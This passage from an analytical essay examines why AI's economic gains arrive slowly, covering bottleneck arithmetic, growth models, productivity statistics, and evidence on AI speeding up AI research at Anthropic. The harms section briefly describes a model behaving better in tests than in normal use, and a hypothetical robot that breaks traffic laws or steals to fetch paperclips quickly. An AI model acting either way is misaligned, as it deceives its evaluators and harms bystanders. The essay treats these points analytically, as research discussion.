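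Few other firms could copy this easily. A company that is tripling in size can create new roles without taking anyone else's, and its employees presumably believe in the product more than most. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring; Experts Question the Report* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article, reports that outside researchers questioned its motives and framing, shortly before an expected stock market listing. So the study is best read as an account of what happens when an organisation with unusually few obstacles uses agents heavily, and even there people's attention became scarce within months.

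### More code, but few more releases

Programming is the best test of whether faster work leads to more finished products, because AI has changed it most and software leaves detailed records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed changes to a program) per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise.

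That is somewhat reassuring about quality. But a developer with a target for pull requests can split one change into two, and nobody needs to reverse a change that works but isn't useful. Doubling the number of changes also doubles the number to review, unless the firm changes its review rules.

A study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). With a 180% increase, each release involved more than twice as much coding activity as before (2.8 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 2.2).

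Part of the difference could be real improvement that the number of releases doesn't measure. Each release may contain more features or fewer faults, and some of the extra code may be for internal tools that a company never releases. In Anthropic's 2025 survey, employees estimated that 27% of their work with Claude was tasks they would not otherwise have done, such as nice-to-have dashboards and small repairs. Some of that work is useful, but people had left it undone because it mattered less than their other work.

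The flat downloads suggest that better releases are not the whole explanation. Elliott reports that AI has helped his clients write code faster but not work out what to do with it. A software company also has to choose which features to build, test them together, explain them to customers and support them afterwards. If only its programmers get faster tools, the result will mostly be more code waiting for other staff to deal with.

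### Who pays when an agent gets it wrong

Automation can also shift blame between organisations, which a firm can't resolve by changing roles within the firm. Banks worry, for example, that an AI agent will make a purchase the customer didn't want. It is unclear whether the customer, the bank, the shop or the agent's developer should pay for it. Peck reports that banks also fear hackers.

Suppose, with invented figures, that letting agents make payments saves a bank 50 cents on each one, and that a wrong payment costs $400 if the bank has to refund it. The bank loses money if it refunds more than one payment in 800. If the agent's developer has to cover the loss instead, the bank could accept a much higher error rate. A bank that doesn't know which rule a court or regulator will apply can't do this calculation, however accurate the agent is, so the safe choice is to wait. Having a person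 approve each payment makes liability clearer, but uses up much of the saving.

These obstacles are consistent with the weak financial results so far. Peck cites Torsten Slok, the chief economist at Apollo, who finds that revenue per worker and profit margins have been flat at large American companies in the S&P 500 outside the seven biggest technology firms. Flat margins make it unlikely that most large firms have already turned faster individual work into much higher profits. AI may still have had benefits that margins don't show, because competition can force companies to pass savings on to customers and the companies are also paying for the AI.

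### New firms with nothing to rearrange

Old firms may not need to reorganise for the economy to change. A start-up can design its jobs around AI agents from the first day, without lawyers or reviewers who are used to older ways of working. If it is cheaper, it can take the old firms' customers. Electrification partly supports this argument, since manufacturers gained most from electric motors when they designed factories around them. But in the telephone industry, some of AT&T's independent rivals installed automatic exchanges long before it did, and AT&T still dominated for decades.

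The AI start-ups in Anthropic's interviews seem to run with very few people. Six of them estimated that without AI they would need, on average, four times as many employees, according to 自由時報. One start-up's chief operating officer said it spends 90% of its operating budget on AI tokens and 10% on people, and saw no need to hire for back-office work that AI could do.

This supports the claim that new firms can avoid much of the reorganisation, but it doesn't show that they can replace old ones. Six firms made the estimate themselves, and nobody compared them with established firms that sell the same thing. A start-up with 10 people that says it would need 40 without AI might instead have stayed at 10 and done less.

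A company with few employees can still have high costs. At the start-up with the 90% token bill, AI costs nine times as much as the staff. If extra employees would cost the same as the current ones, AI saves money only if the company would otherwise need more than 10 times its present staff, well above the average estimate of four times. Token prices may fall, and some of the tokens may go into the product the company sells rather than its office work. But on these figures, the company's advantage could just as easily be speed or the ability to offer something new as a lower price.

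The faster new firms grow, the sooner they could matter. If they start with 1% of a market, they will have half of it in less than six years if their share doubles every year, but it will take more than 21 years if their share grows by 20% a year. The threat of losing customers can also push old firms to reorganise sooner. Jeff Christian, an executive recruiter whom Peck interviewed, has seen some companies replace 20 to 30% of their senior leaders because those leaders could not adapt to AI.

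Start-ups find it harder to grow when their customers are old organisations. Companies that buy invoice software from a start-up have to persuade their invoice clerks and change their procedures before the product saves them much. The start-up also has to work with its customers' old systems and missing records. Other fields are difficult or impossible for new firms to enter. A new bank needs a licence and the trust of depositors, and no start-up can compete with the Office of Personnel Management for the right to process federal pensions.

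## How the steps left to people limit the gain

A firm that rearranges its work can hand more steps to machines, but the steps it leaves to people still limit how fast the whole process can go. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl similarly pointed out that adding processors to a computer can't speed up the part of a program that has to run in sequence. The same arithmetic, now known as Amdahl's law, applies to processing invoices and, with some changes, to whole economies.

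### The speed-up formula

Suppose a process takes one unit of time, and a machine does a share *s* of it *k* times as fast as people did. The remaining steps still take 1 − s, and the automated ones now take s ÷ k. The whole process therefore goes

1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s ÷ k)

times as fast as before. As the machine gets faster, s ÷ k shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1 ÷ (1 − s). Automating half of the time can at most double the speed, and automating four fifths of it can at most make the process five times as fast.

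| Share of time automated | Machine 10 times as fast | Machine 100 times as fast | Instant machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

Suppose the steps in a job are done one after another, and the ones left to people take as long as before. If those steps made up half of the original time, the whole job can go at most twice as fast, so improving an already fast machine adds little. With a very fast machine, raising the automated share from 95% to 99% takes the job from about 20 times its original speed to about 100 times, a larger increase than automating the first 95% produced.

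Suppose that entering and matching an invoice takes two of the 9.2 days that the average accounts department needs to process it, and queries and approvals take the rest. Software that enters and matches invoices instantly would cut the total to 7.2 days, only 1.3 times as fast. But most of those days are waiting time. If staff work on each invoice for ten minutes, and spend eight of them on entering and matching, the same software cuts the labour by four fifths. The firm can then handle five times as many invoices per hour of work, though its suppliers are paid only two days sooner. So the share in the formula has to be a share of whatever we want to reduce, which here could be days or labour.

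Automation also changes which improvement is worth making next. Before the software, halving the time for queries and approvals would have made the process 1.6 times as fast. Once the software has removed the other two days, the same change doubles the speed.

The formula assumes that the steps happen one after another and that the steps left to people take as long as before. A firm can exceed the limit by running steps side by side or dropping an approval. It can also gain less than the formula predicts, as in the legal department where faster drafting only lengthened the senior lawyer's backlog.

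### Weak links in a whole economy

Tasks in an economy can depend on one another even though they don't form a single queue. Economists call tasks complements when having more of one makes the others more valuable but can't replace them. For example, a hospital with unlimited scans but no surgeons can't perform surgery. Such tasks are also called weak links, or O-rings, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

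Growth models usually express this as

Y = (Y₁ʳ + Y₂ʳ + …)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Y is total output, and Y₁, Y₂ and so on are the amounts of each task. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is below 1, every task is essential, and total output stays finite even with an infinite amount of some tasks. If σ is 1 or more, total output has no such limit.

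Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this kind of model to AI in a 2019 book chapter. When machines make some things cheaply, people spend a smaller share of their income on them, so growth comes to depend on whatever is essential and hard to improve. The economist William Baumol described the same effect in the 1960s with the example of a string quartet, which takes as many players and minutes to perform as it ever did. In the 2019 model, an economy can automate nearly everything and still grow slowly, but growth can accelerate without limit if AI takes over all the work of both production and research.

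Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, put numbers on the limit. If machines become infinitely good at tasks that account for a share *s* of the economy, and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

When σ is one half, this is 1 ÷ (1 − s), the same limit as for the invoice. Software makes up about 2% of US GDP, so producing unlimited software for nothing would raise GDP by about 2%. Jones and Tonetti also consider work someone could do remotely at a computer, which they put at a third of GDP. Infinite productivity in that work would raise output by half if σ is one half, and by less than a fifth if σ is 0.3, the value they prefer.

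Computers provide one piece of evidence for a low σ. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Charles Jones's observation that a desk computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, though nobody is 100 million times more productive. Jones and Tonetti report that the share of US business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. That share should have grown if computing could easily replace other inputs.

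Jones and Tonetti's history also suggests that growth comes mainly from automating new tasks. They estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating further tasks in 1950, but machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did, at least 87% of the growth since then in total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) would not have happened. That figure is fragile because it relies on ChatGPT's judgments of which tasks firms had automated in each period. If firms actually automated tasks at half the rate ChatGPT estimated, Jones and Tonetti would have almost no evidence that machines in the business sector improved much faster than workers.

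They then simulate two futures. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and average income in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. If machines throughout the economy start improving as fast as those in the computer industry have, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040.

### Acemoglu's estimate of small gains

The best-known low estimate comes from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he calculated that AI would raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. MIT Sloan puts the corresponding rise in US GDP at close to 1%.

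The method rests on Hulten's theorem, which holds that the gain to an economy is roughly the share of it that a technology affects multiplied by the average saving there. *AI Economics* (2026) breaks this into four inputs, for which Acemoglu used these values:

| Input | Acemoglu's value |
|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI could affect, weighted by pay | 19.9% |
| Share of those tasks that firms could profitably give to AI within ten years | 23% |
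| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% |
| Labour saved on each task | 27% |

Multiplying these gives 0.66%. Acemoglu thought even this might be too high, because the early experiments had tested AI on tasks that are easy to learn, and he expected smaller savings on harder ones. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, reports that in June 2026 Acemoglu still expected a gain of roughly 0.55% over the next decade.

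The 23% is the most outdated input. It comes from Svanberg and colleagues' study of computer vision, which was done before general-purpose models cut development costs. Connecting and supervising a model still costs money, but there is no longer much reason to expect cost to rule out automating 77% of suitable office work.

The 27% is also out of date. It averages two experiments with early language models, one on customer service and one on writing, in which AI helped people who still did the task. Agents can now do many such tasks from start to finish. According to *AI Economics*, Anthropic's calculation uses a similar share of tasks to Acemoglu's but far larger time savings. It gives an extra 1.8 percentage points of productivity growth a year, or between 0.7 and 1.2 points after allowing for failures and bottlenecks. Even 0.7 points a year adds up to about 7% over ten years. However,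 Anthropic's *Estimating productivity gains* relies on Claude's estimates of how long tasks take, and people bring Claude the tasks they expect it to speed up.

The share of tasks that AI affects is harder to update. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) estimates that AI could do at least half of the activities in 42% of jobs. This is a share of jobs, so it isn't comparable with Acemoglu's 19.9% of tasks.

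If we keep Acemoglu's other inputs but assume that 80% of the suitable tasks are profitable to automate and that AI saves half the labour on each, the gain is 4.3%. Both assumptions are guesses, but they show how much the result depends on inputs that nobody has measured well. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel had already questioned some of Acemoglu's empirical choices in 2024, and they estimated a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times his figure.

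Changing the inputs doesn't answer the objection that the method leaves out the largest possible effects. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that AI could double productivity growth just by making research depend more on computing and less on scarce researchers, and criticises Acemoglu's paper for dismissing such possibilities in a single sentence. His number is best read as an estimate of early language models' effect on existing tasks.

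### Ways round a bottleneck

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the disagreement about growth to weak links, which economists treat as a serious constraint and AI researchers mostly don't. The optimists have good reasons, the simplest being that firms and customers can change how they do things. If senior lawyers are too busy to check contracts, a firm can persuade clients to accept a standard contract that needs no checking. Airlines didn't need faster check-in staff once passengers could check in on their phones.

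Cheap output also changes what people buy. Most people who listen to a string quartet today play a recording, which costs almost nothing per listener, so the need for four players limits the number of concerts but not how much music people can hear. If AI makes private tuition nearly free, some families may buy much more of it and care less about the size of school classes. A task that looked essential would then have a substitute. Past estimates of σ may understate this effect, because they measure how people responded to machines that could do only some kinds of work.

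Workers can move as well. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, use the same kind of model as Jones and Tonetti, with complementary tasks, and suppose that machines do 90% of tasks at almost no cost. If σ is one half and all the people and equipment that this frees move to the remaining 10%, output rises a hundredfold. With the same formulas, we can work out how much of that comes from the move:

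| With 10% of tasks left | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody moves to the remaining tasks | 2.7 times | 10 times |
| Everyone moves to the remaining tasks | 27 times | 100 times |

Moving everyone to the remaining tasks multiplies the result by ten in both columns, because each task gets ten times as many people. In practice, an invoice clerk can't become an electrician in a month, and some clerks never will. Jones and Tonetti's small figures for software and remote work are for the case where nobody moves, so they are a better guide to the first few years than to the long run. Their simulations, by contrast, let workers move.

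Erdil and Besiroglu point out weaknesses in their own calculation. Machines won't supply unlimited amounts of work, and if AI only increased the input to each task tenfold, output could rise at most tenfold even with full automation. No one knows whether the share of tasks that AI can't do cheaply will be 10% or 25%. And a hundredfold increase spread over a century and a half would mean growth of only about 3% a year. They still gave roughly even odds that widespread automation would cause explosive growth (more than 30% a year) before 2100.

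Automating all essential work would have a different kind of effect from automating most of it. In *We Won’t be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) separates bottleneck work, such as producing energy or growing food, from supplementary work, such as hospitality or the arts, which the economy could keep growing without. In the model, machines eventually do all the bottleneck work. People may still do some supplementary work, but this no longer limits growth, and output grows as fast as the supply of computing power.

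Human work still has value in this model, but pay for it can't exceed the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work. If enough computing power to do an hour of an electrician's work costs $30, nobody will pay an electrician more than $30 for it, however rich the economy becomes. Restrepo finds that wages would on average still be higher than before such AI existed. But labour's share of income would fall towards zero. For example, if wages total $15 trillion in a $30 trillion economy, and output then grows to $300 trillion while wages only double, labour's share falls from 50% to 10%.

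Restrepo, who sits on an economic advisory council for Anthropic, reaches this result by assuming that AI can do every kind of work at some finite cost and that computing power grows without limit. Jones and Tonetti leave the first assumption open and find that the outcome depends on it. They keep σ at 0.3 and vary only the share of tasks that machines can never do. If that share is 3%, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which people themselves improve. If the share is zero and machines reach the last task in finite time, growth explodes, and it does so before 2060 if machines improve as they have in the computer industry.

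The two sides disagree mainly about whether people will keep any task that the economy can't do without. The value of σ matters too, but mostly for how much happens before machines reach the last tasks. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), for example, predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, largely because it expects automation to come sooner than Jones and Tonetti allow. Today's growth figures can't show which side is right, because in Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, an economy whose growth later explodes is indistinguishable for 75 years from one that later stagnates.

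### New medicines

Delays in medicine cause deaths as well as lost income, but some of the slow steps exist for good reason. To develop a drug, researchers choose a target in the body, design a molecule that acts on it, and test the molecule in cells and animals. Three phases of human trials follow, then a regulator's review. BIO, the American biotechnology industry's trade association, found that for drugs developed between 2011 and 2020, the three phases took an average of 2.3, 3.6 and 3.3 years, and the review took another 1.3, for a total of 10.5 years.

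AI has so far shortened mainly the stages before the trials. If those early stages take five years, developing a drug takes 15.5 years in total, and an AI that did them instantly would make the process only 1.5 times as fast. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target for a fatal lung disease and to design a drug for it, and said it had a candidate within about 18 months. The results of a trial in 71 patients came out several years later, in 2025, and the trial was too small to establish that the drug works.

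Covid vaccines are an even more extreme case. Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and American regulators authorised it in December. Design took less than 1% of that time, so better design software could have saved almost none of it. Changes in how people organised and paid for the work saved far more, helping to cut the other steps from the usual ten years to 11 months. Governments paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and companies overlapped the phases of their trials. The virus was also so common that the trials quickly had enough infections to compare.

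Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes these limits in his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". He asks what AI can achieve when intelligence is plentiful but other things are scarce, and calls this the "marginal returns to intelligence". Experiments on cells and animals take a certain amount of time, some data don't exist, and laws and habits slow the use of new findings. He still expects powerful AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten.

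His main argument is that trials are slow largely because most drugs work only slightly better than a placebo. The statistics support this, because the number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect. A drug that works twice as well needs only about a quarter as many patients, and since recruiting them is often slow, that could save years. A stronger drug saves less time when the disease develops slowly. To learn whether a drug prevents dementia over ten years, researchers have to wait ten years, unless they can find an early sign, such as a protein in the blood, that reliably predicts the outcome. AI may help find such a sign, but regulators will want it checked against patients who did and did not become ill.

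AI may increase the number of new drugs before it shortens the time each takes to develop. BIO found that about 8% of the drugs that entered human trials won approval. If AI helped companies choose better candidates and doubled that rate, the same number of candidates would produce twice as many medicines, although each would still take a decade. The low success rate is also the best argument against skipping trials, because without them patients would mostly get drugs that don't work or aren't safe.

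After a drug is approved, insurers still have to agree to pay for it, doctors have to learn when to prescribe it, and patients have to take it. All these delays, including the ones that protect later patients, harm people who are ill now.

### Productivity and profits in 2026

Productivity in the United States is growing faster than it did before the pandemic, but the growth is near its long-run average and well short of explosive. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that output per hour in the nonfarm business sector, which covers most of the private economy, rose 2.4% in the year to the third quarter. It has grown by an average of 2.3% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% in the 12 years before that and 2.2% since 1947.

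Quarterly productivity figures are far too noisy to test Acemoglu's estimate of AI's effect. The first estimate of third-quarter growth was an annual rate of 3.6%, later revised to 4.9%, the highest since 2020. That revision alone changed the level of productivity by about 0.3%, which is more than half the total effect he expects AI to have in ten years.

Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve Board, conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effect on national productivity appears small so far and that most of the recent pickup began before generative AI spread. They finished most of their analysis in June. By contrast, Imas argues in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that large upward revisions to the data now show signs of gains from AI, and notes that the economist Jason Furman has moved to a similar view.

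Gains from AI should appear first in the industries that use it most. Output per worker in the information sector, which includes publishing, telecommunications and data centres, rose 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, according to FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). Growth has averaged 7.7% since 2010, so about six percentage points of the rise are unusual. The sector employs 1.8% of workers and produces roughly a twentieth of US output, so even if AI caused all of the unusual growth, it would have added only about 0.3 percentage points to growth in the whole economy. This is consistent with AI making a few industries much more productive while the rest change slowly, although one good year in a volatile sector is weak evidence.

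Workers report much larger gains. In a survey by METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, the median respondent said AI tools had made their work three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. The speed-up formula gives that difference if AI tripled the speed of 43% to 75% of their work. Respondents may also have overestimated their gains. METR's own staff, who know of earlier studies in which people misjudged how much AI had helped them, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

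The profit figures are also mixed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that nonfinancial corporations' profits per unit of output rose 18.7% in a year, while Torsten Slok found flat margins at S&P 500 companies outside the seven largest technology firms. Both can be true if those seven earned much of the increase. High profits at companies that sell AI or computing don't show that their customers are gaining. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) finds that executives increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity with investors, but executives have a reason to make their AI spending sound worthwhile.

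Workers' share of output fell to 52.7% in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Automation would lower this share, as it does in Restrepo's model, but a single year of high profits can also lower it.

### The productivity J-curve

National statistics miss some of what firms produce, so weak productivity figures don't prove that AI is achieving little. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described the problem in "The Productivity J-Curve" (2021). A firm that adopts a major new technology has to retrain staff, clean up records and redesign procedures. Statisticians count a new factory as investment, and therefore as output, but they miss most of this work.

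Suppose a firm has 100 workers and sales of $20 million a year. It takes ten of them off their normal work for a year to redesign its procedures around AI, and sales fall to $18 million. Measured output per worker drops by 10%, even though those ten people have made something valuable. When they return to their old jobs, the new procedures lift sales to $24 million. Measured productivity then jumps, and it overstates the firm's efficiency because it leaves out the earlier investment that made the increase possible. On a graph, the dip and climb look roughly like a J.

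Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that counting the hidden investment that went with computers and software would have put US total factor productivity 15.9% above the official level by the end of 2017. If AI needs as much reorganisation as computers did, current figures could be missing substantial gains. Nomura and Tatsumi (2026), in *AI Deployment and Productivity*, agree that the work of deploying AI absorbs some of its early benefits. But they warn that measured productivity may already be overstated if statistics undercount the services that firms buy to install AI, such as consulting and systems integration.

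The J-curve is easy to misuse, since a believer can read low productivity as a sign of hidden investment and high productivity as the return on it. The law firm spent time on an agent for checking conflicts of interest that it shelved and never used. That time created no asset, but in the statistics it looks the same as the first year of a successful reorganisation. Telling the two apart takes several years of data on the same firms, including what they spent on retraining and redesign and whether their output later rose enough to cover that spending.

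## Which harms slow adoption holds back and which it does not

The steps that delay the gains from AI may delay its harms too. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the fullest argument for this, and it separates invention from adoption and diffusion. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool people can keep under control and expect it to change society over decades. The word doesn't mean unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

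### Why slowness might protect people

Narayanan and Kapoor start from the claim that AI does harm mainly where people use it. A model that would give dangerous medical advice hurts nobody while it stays in a laboratory. They therefore think their conclusion would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast.

People and organisations also change their habits slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study that found 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but so infrequently that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Use has grown since then. Their reply to critics, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, argues that fitting a tool into people's work takes time even when everyone can get it instantly.

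Adoption is slowest where mistakes are most serious. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, such as whether a defendant will reoffend or a parent will mistreat a child. Most of these systems use decades-old statistical methods with a few hand-picked inputs. One major reason is that complex models are hard to test for every situation that might arise. Self-driving cars took more than two decades for a similar reason. Developers could safely expand each round of road tests only a little beyond the last.

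The delay also gives people time to find faults. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot that is told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible, and so ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips. Its owner would shut it down long before anyone trusted it with something important. Careless companies can also lose their business. Among self-driving car developers, Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, while the more cautious Waymo has the best safety results.

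This is convincing for a product that causes visible accidents, but less convincing when the harm is hard to trace, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge about social media. Recommendation algorithms spread widely, researchers still dispute how much damage they do, and regulators have been slow to act. A trial period also protects people less if a model behaves better in tests than in normal use. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem that developers can keep working on after release.

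*AI is not normal technology*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, objects that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first even if AI is unlike earlier technologies. That is a fair point about the long run, but slow adoption still protects against the harms it holds back for as long as it lasts.

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay excludes military AI, and a reviewer on the legal site Jotwell notes that its argument doesn't extend to laws on harms that AI already causes, such as deepfakes and lost jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor also don't rely on slow adoption to stop criminals. They argue that a model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to tell whether it is for marketing or fraud, so the main defences have to be email filters, safer browsers and trained staff.

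### Who has to use AI before anyone is hurt

Slow adoption delays a harm only if somebody who is slow to adopt AI has to use it first. Sorting harms by who that is gives a rough guide:

| Harm | Who has to use AI first | Do slow employers and public bodies delay it? |
|---|---|---|
| Job losses, wrong automated decisions | The employer or public body | Mostly |
| Risks from AI research that speeds itself up | The AI company | No |
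| Intrusion and fraud | One outsider, against a target already online | No |

Some harms are hard to place in either group. A translator can lose work because clients have started using a chatbot, even if no translation agency has changed anything. Civilians can be hurt by a foreign army's AI, however cautious their own government is. But criminals can attack a firm through its AI agents only if the firm has adopted them.

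Most of the differences in the table come from whether AI is used by an organisation or an individual. Narayanan's slides, which have the same title as the essay, give individuals who make simple apps with AI as an example of early adoption. A fraudster is in a similar position, because someone working alone doesn't need clean records, a manager's signature or a regulator's approval, and can tolerate a tool that fails nine times out of ten if the tenth attempt makes money.

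### Jobs and automated decisions

If slow adoption holds back job losses, there should be few of them so far, mostly in the occupations that use AI most. American data roughly fit this. In Anthropic's study of observed exposure, Massenkoff and McCrory compared unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers with that among the 30% whose jobs had no measurable exposure. The gap had barely changed since ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The method could detect a change of about one percentage point, so it would have picked up a doubling of the exposed group's unemployment from 3% to 6%, but it could have missed a rise of less than a point.

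Hiring of young people does seem to have slowed. Massenkoff and McCrory estimate that after ChatGPT's release, the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started new jobs in highly exposed occupations was 14% lower than in 2022. They found no such fall for older workers. The result is only just statistically significant, and some of these young people may have stayed in their old jobs, found other work or gone back to college. But the estimate agrees with a study of payroll records by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, which found a 6–16% fall in employment in exposed occupations for the same age group, mainly because of slower hiring.

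A slowdown in hiring can seriously hurt new workers while barely changing total employment. Suppose a firm has 1,000 employees and normally replaces the 100 who leave each year. If it cuts hiring by 14%, it hires 86 people instead of 100, and its workforce shrinks by only 1.4% in a year. Gradual adoption therefore protects people who already have a job much better than people looking for their first.

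Most of the firms Anthropic interviewed had hired less because of AI, and employers can stop hiring before they have automated anything. If managers leave a post empty because they expect an agent to do the work next year, a graduate loses the opportunity now, even if the attempt to automate it later fails. Slow adoption wouldn't prevent that harm and could make it more wasteful, since nobody would be doing the work in the meantime. In employment figures, such a firm looks the same as one that has already automated the job.

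Delay gives firmer protection against wrong automated decisions. A welfare office that hasn't installed an AI system can't use it to refuse someone's claim, and can learn from the mistakes of any offices that have. But its claimants still depend on tired caseworkers or an old statistical formula, which can also be wrong. In medicine, delay also leads to deaths when the new system or drug is better than what patients have now.

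### AI companies automate their own work first

The obstacles that slow most organisations are much weaker inside an AI company. Much of its work is code and experiments, which software already records, and its employees can use a new model before customers do. Anthropic's agents already work far more hours than its employees.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence on what this has done to AI research. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that a small team spent 11 weeks on the assessment. The team examined results from released and unreleased models, data on computing and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR was confident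 that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to help from AI. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, progress without that help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

The estimate is uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may be slower. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, so outsiders can't check the conclusion properly.

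In a separate calculation, Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) uses Anthropic's figure that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, Kwa concludes, coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' effective output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. The assumptions matter because, under the speed-up formula, if coding became eight times as fast and nothing else changed, a researcher's whole job would go twice as fast only if coding had taken up 57% of the time.

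By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of its newest models, finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at the company. It also finds that Google is automating some components of the research while people remain involved. Both can be true because automating some steps does little to speed up the whole process if the steps left to people take most of the time.

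The two companies may really differ, since Anthropic has reorganised unusually heavily around agents. They may also have chosen different baselines and measures. Executives' statements don't settle the question. At the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). By this the article means AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. Such help can be useful without speeding up progress beyond its earlier trend, and the head of a lab has a commercial interest in sounding impressive.

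Anthropic's safety policy has a warning threshold for this kind of progress. Anthropic meets it if it sees its models improving, or expects them to improve, twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to the research, and if automated research plausibly explains the change (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't part of the assessment, thought Anthropic had already met the threshold. In an amended securities filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold based on what it expected from future models, not what it had observed.

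This doesn't mean that anyone has been hurt. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, though it thought they might already have crossed the warning threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor could argue that faster research is dangerous only once people use the results.

But AI companies use AI too. Their agents can write the code that trains and tests the next model, so a mistake in that code can affect a product before any customer or regulator has seen it. A hospital that takes four years to approve a new system does not slow this down. Faster research also gives everyone else less time to prepare. During the hospital's four-year approval, eight major models will come out if releases are six months apart, and 16 if they are three months apart.

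Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasises that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. That is weaker than evidence that none exists. Employees' attention is already scarce at Anthropic, and most of the measured progress so far has been on work that a computer can check.

### Do attackers gain more from the delay than defenders?

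New models become available to careful and careless users at about the same time. This suggests that slow adoption could make online crime worse, because an attacker can start using a better model the day it is released, while thousands of organisations have to test and install each improvement to their defences.

A firm is exposed to a newly discovered software flaw from the first working attack until it installs the fix. Suppose, with invented figures, that attackers used to need 30 days to exploit a published flaw and a firm took 20 days to install the fix, leaving ten days to spare. If AI cuts the attackers' time to three days and the firm still takes 20, it is exposed for 17 days. Holding off on buying AI does nothing to shorten that exposure.

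After finding a flaw, defenders also have to confirm that it is real, write a fix and make sure the fix doesn't break anything else. A company such as Microsoft employs people to do this and can send the fix automatically to many of its customers, whereas volunteers maintain much open-source software.

Defenders faced a serious test of their speed in October, when researchers using OpenAI and Google models to audit PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, found two critical flaws. They reported the flaws, and PHP's developers released emergency fixes on October 21, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) describes how word leaked early and many people feared that attackers with AI would be faster than website owners. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to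 their sites.

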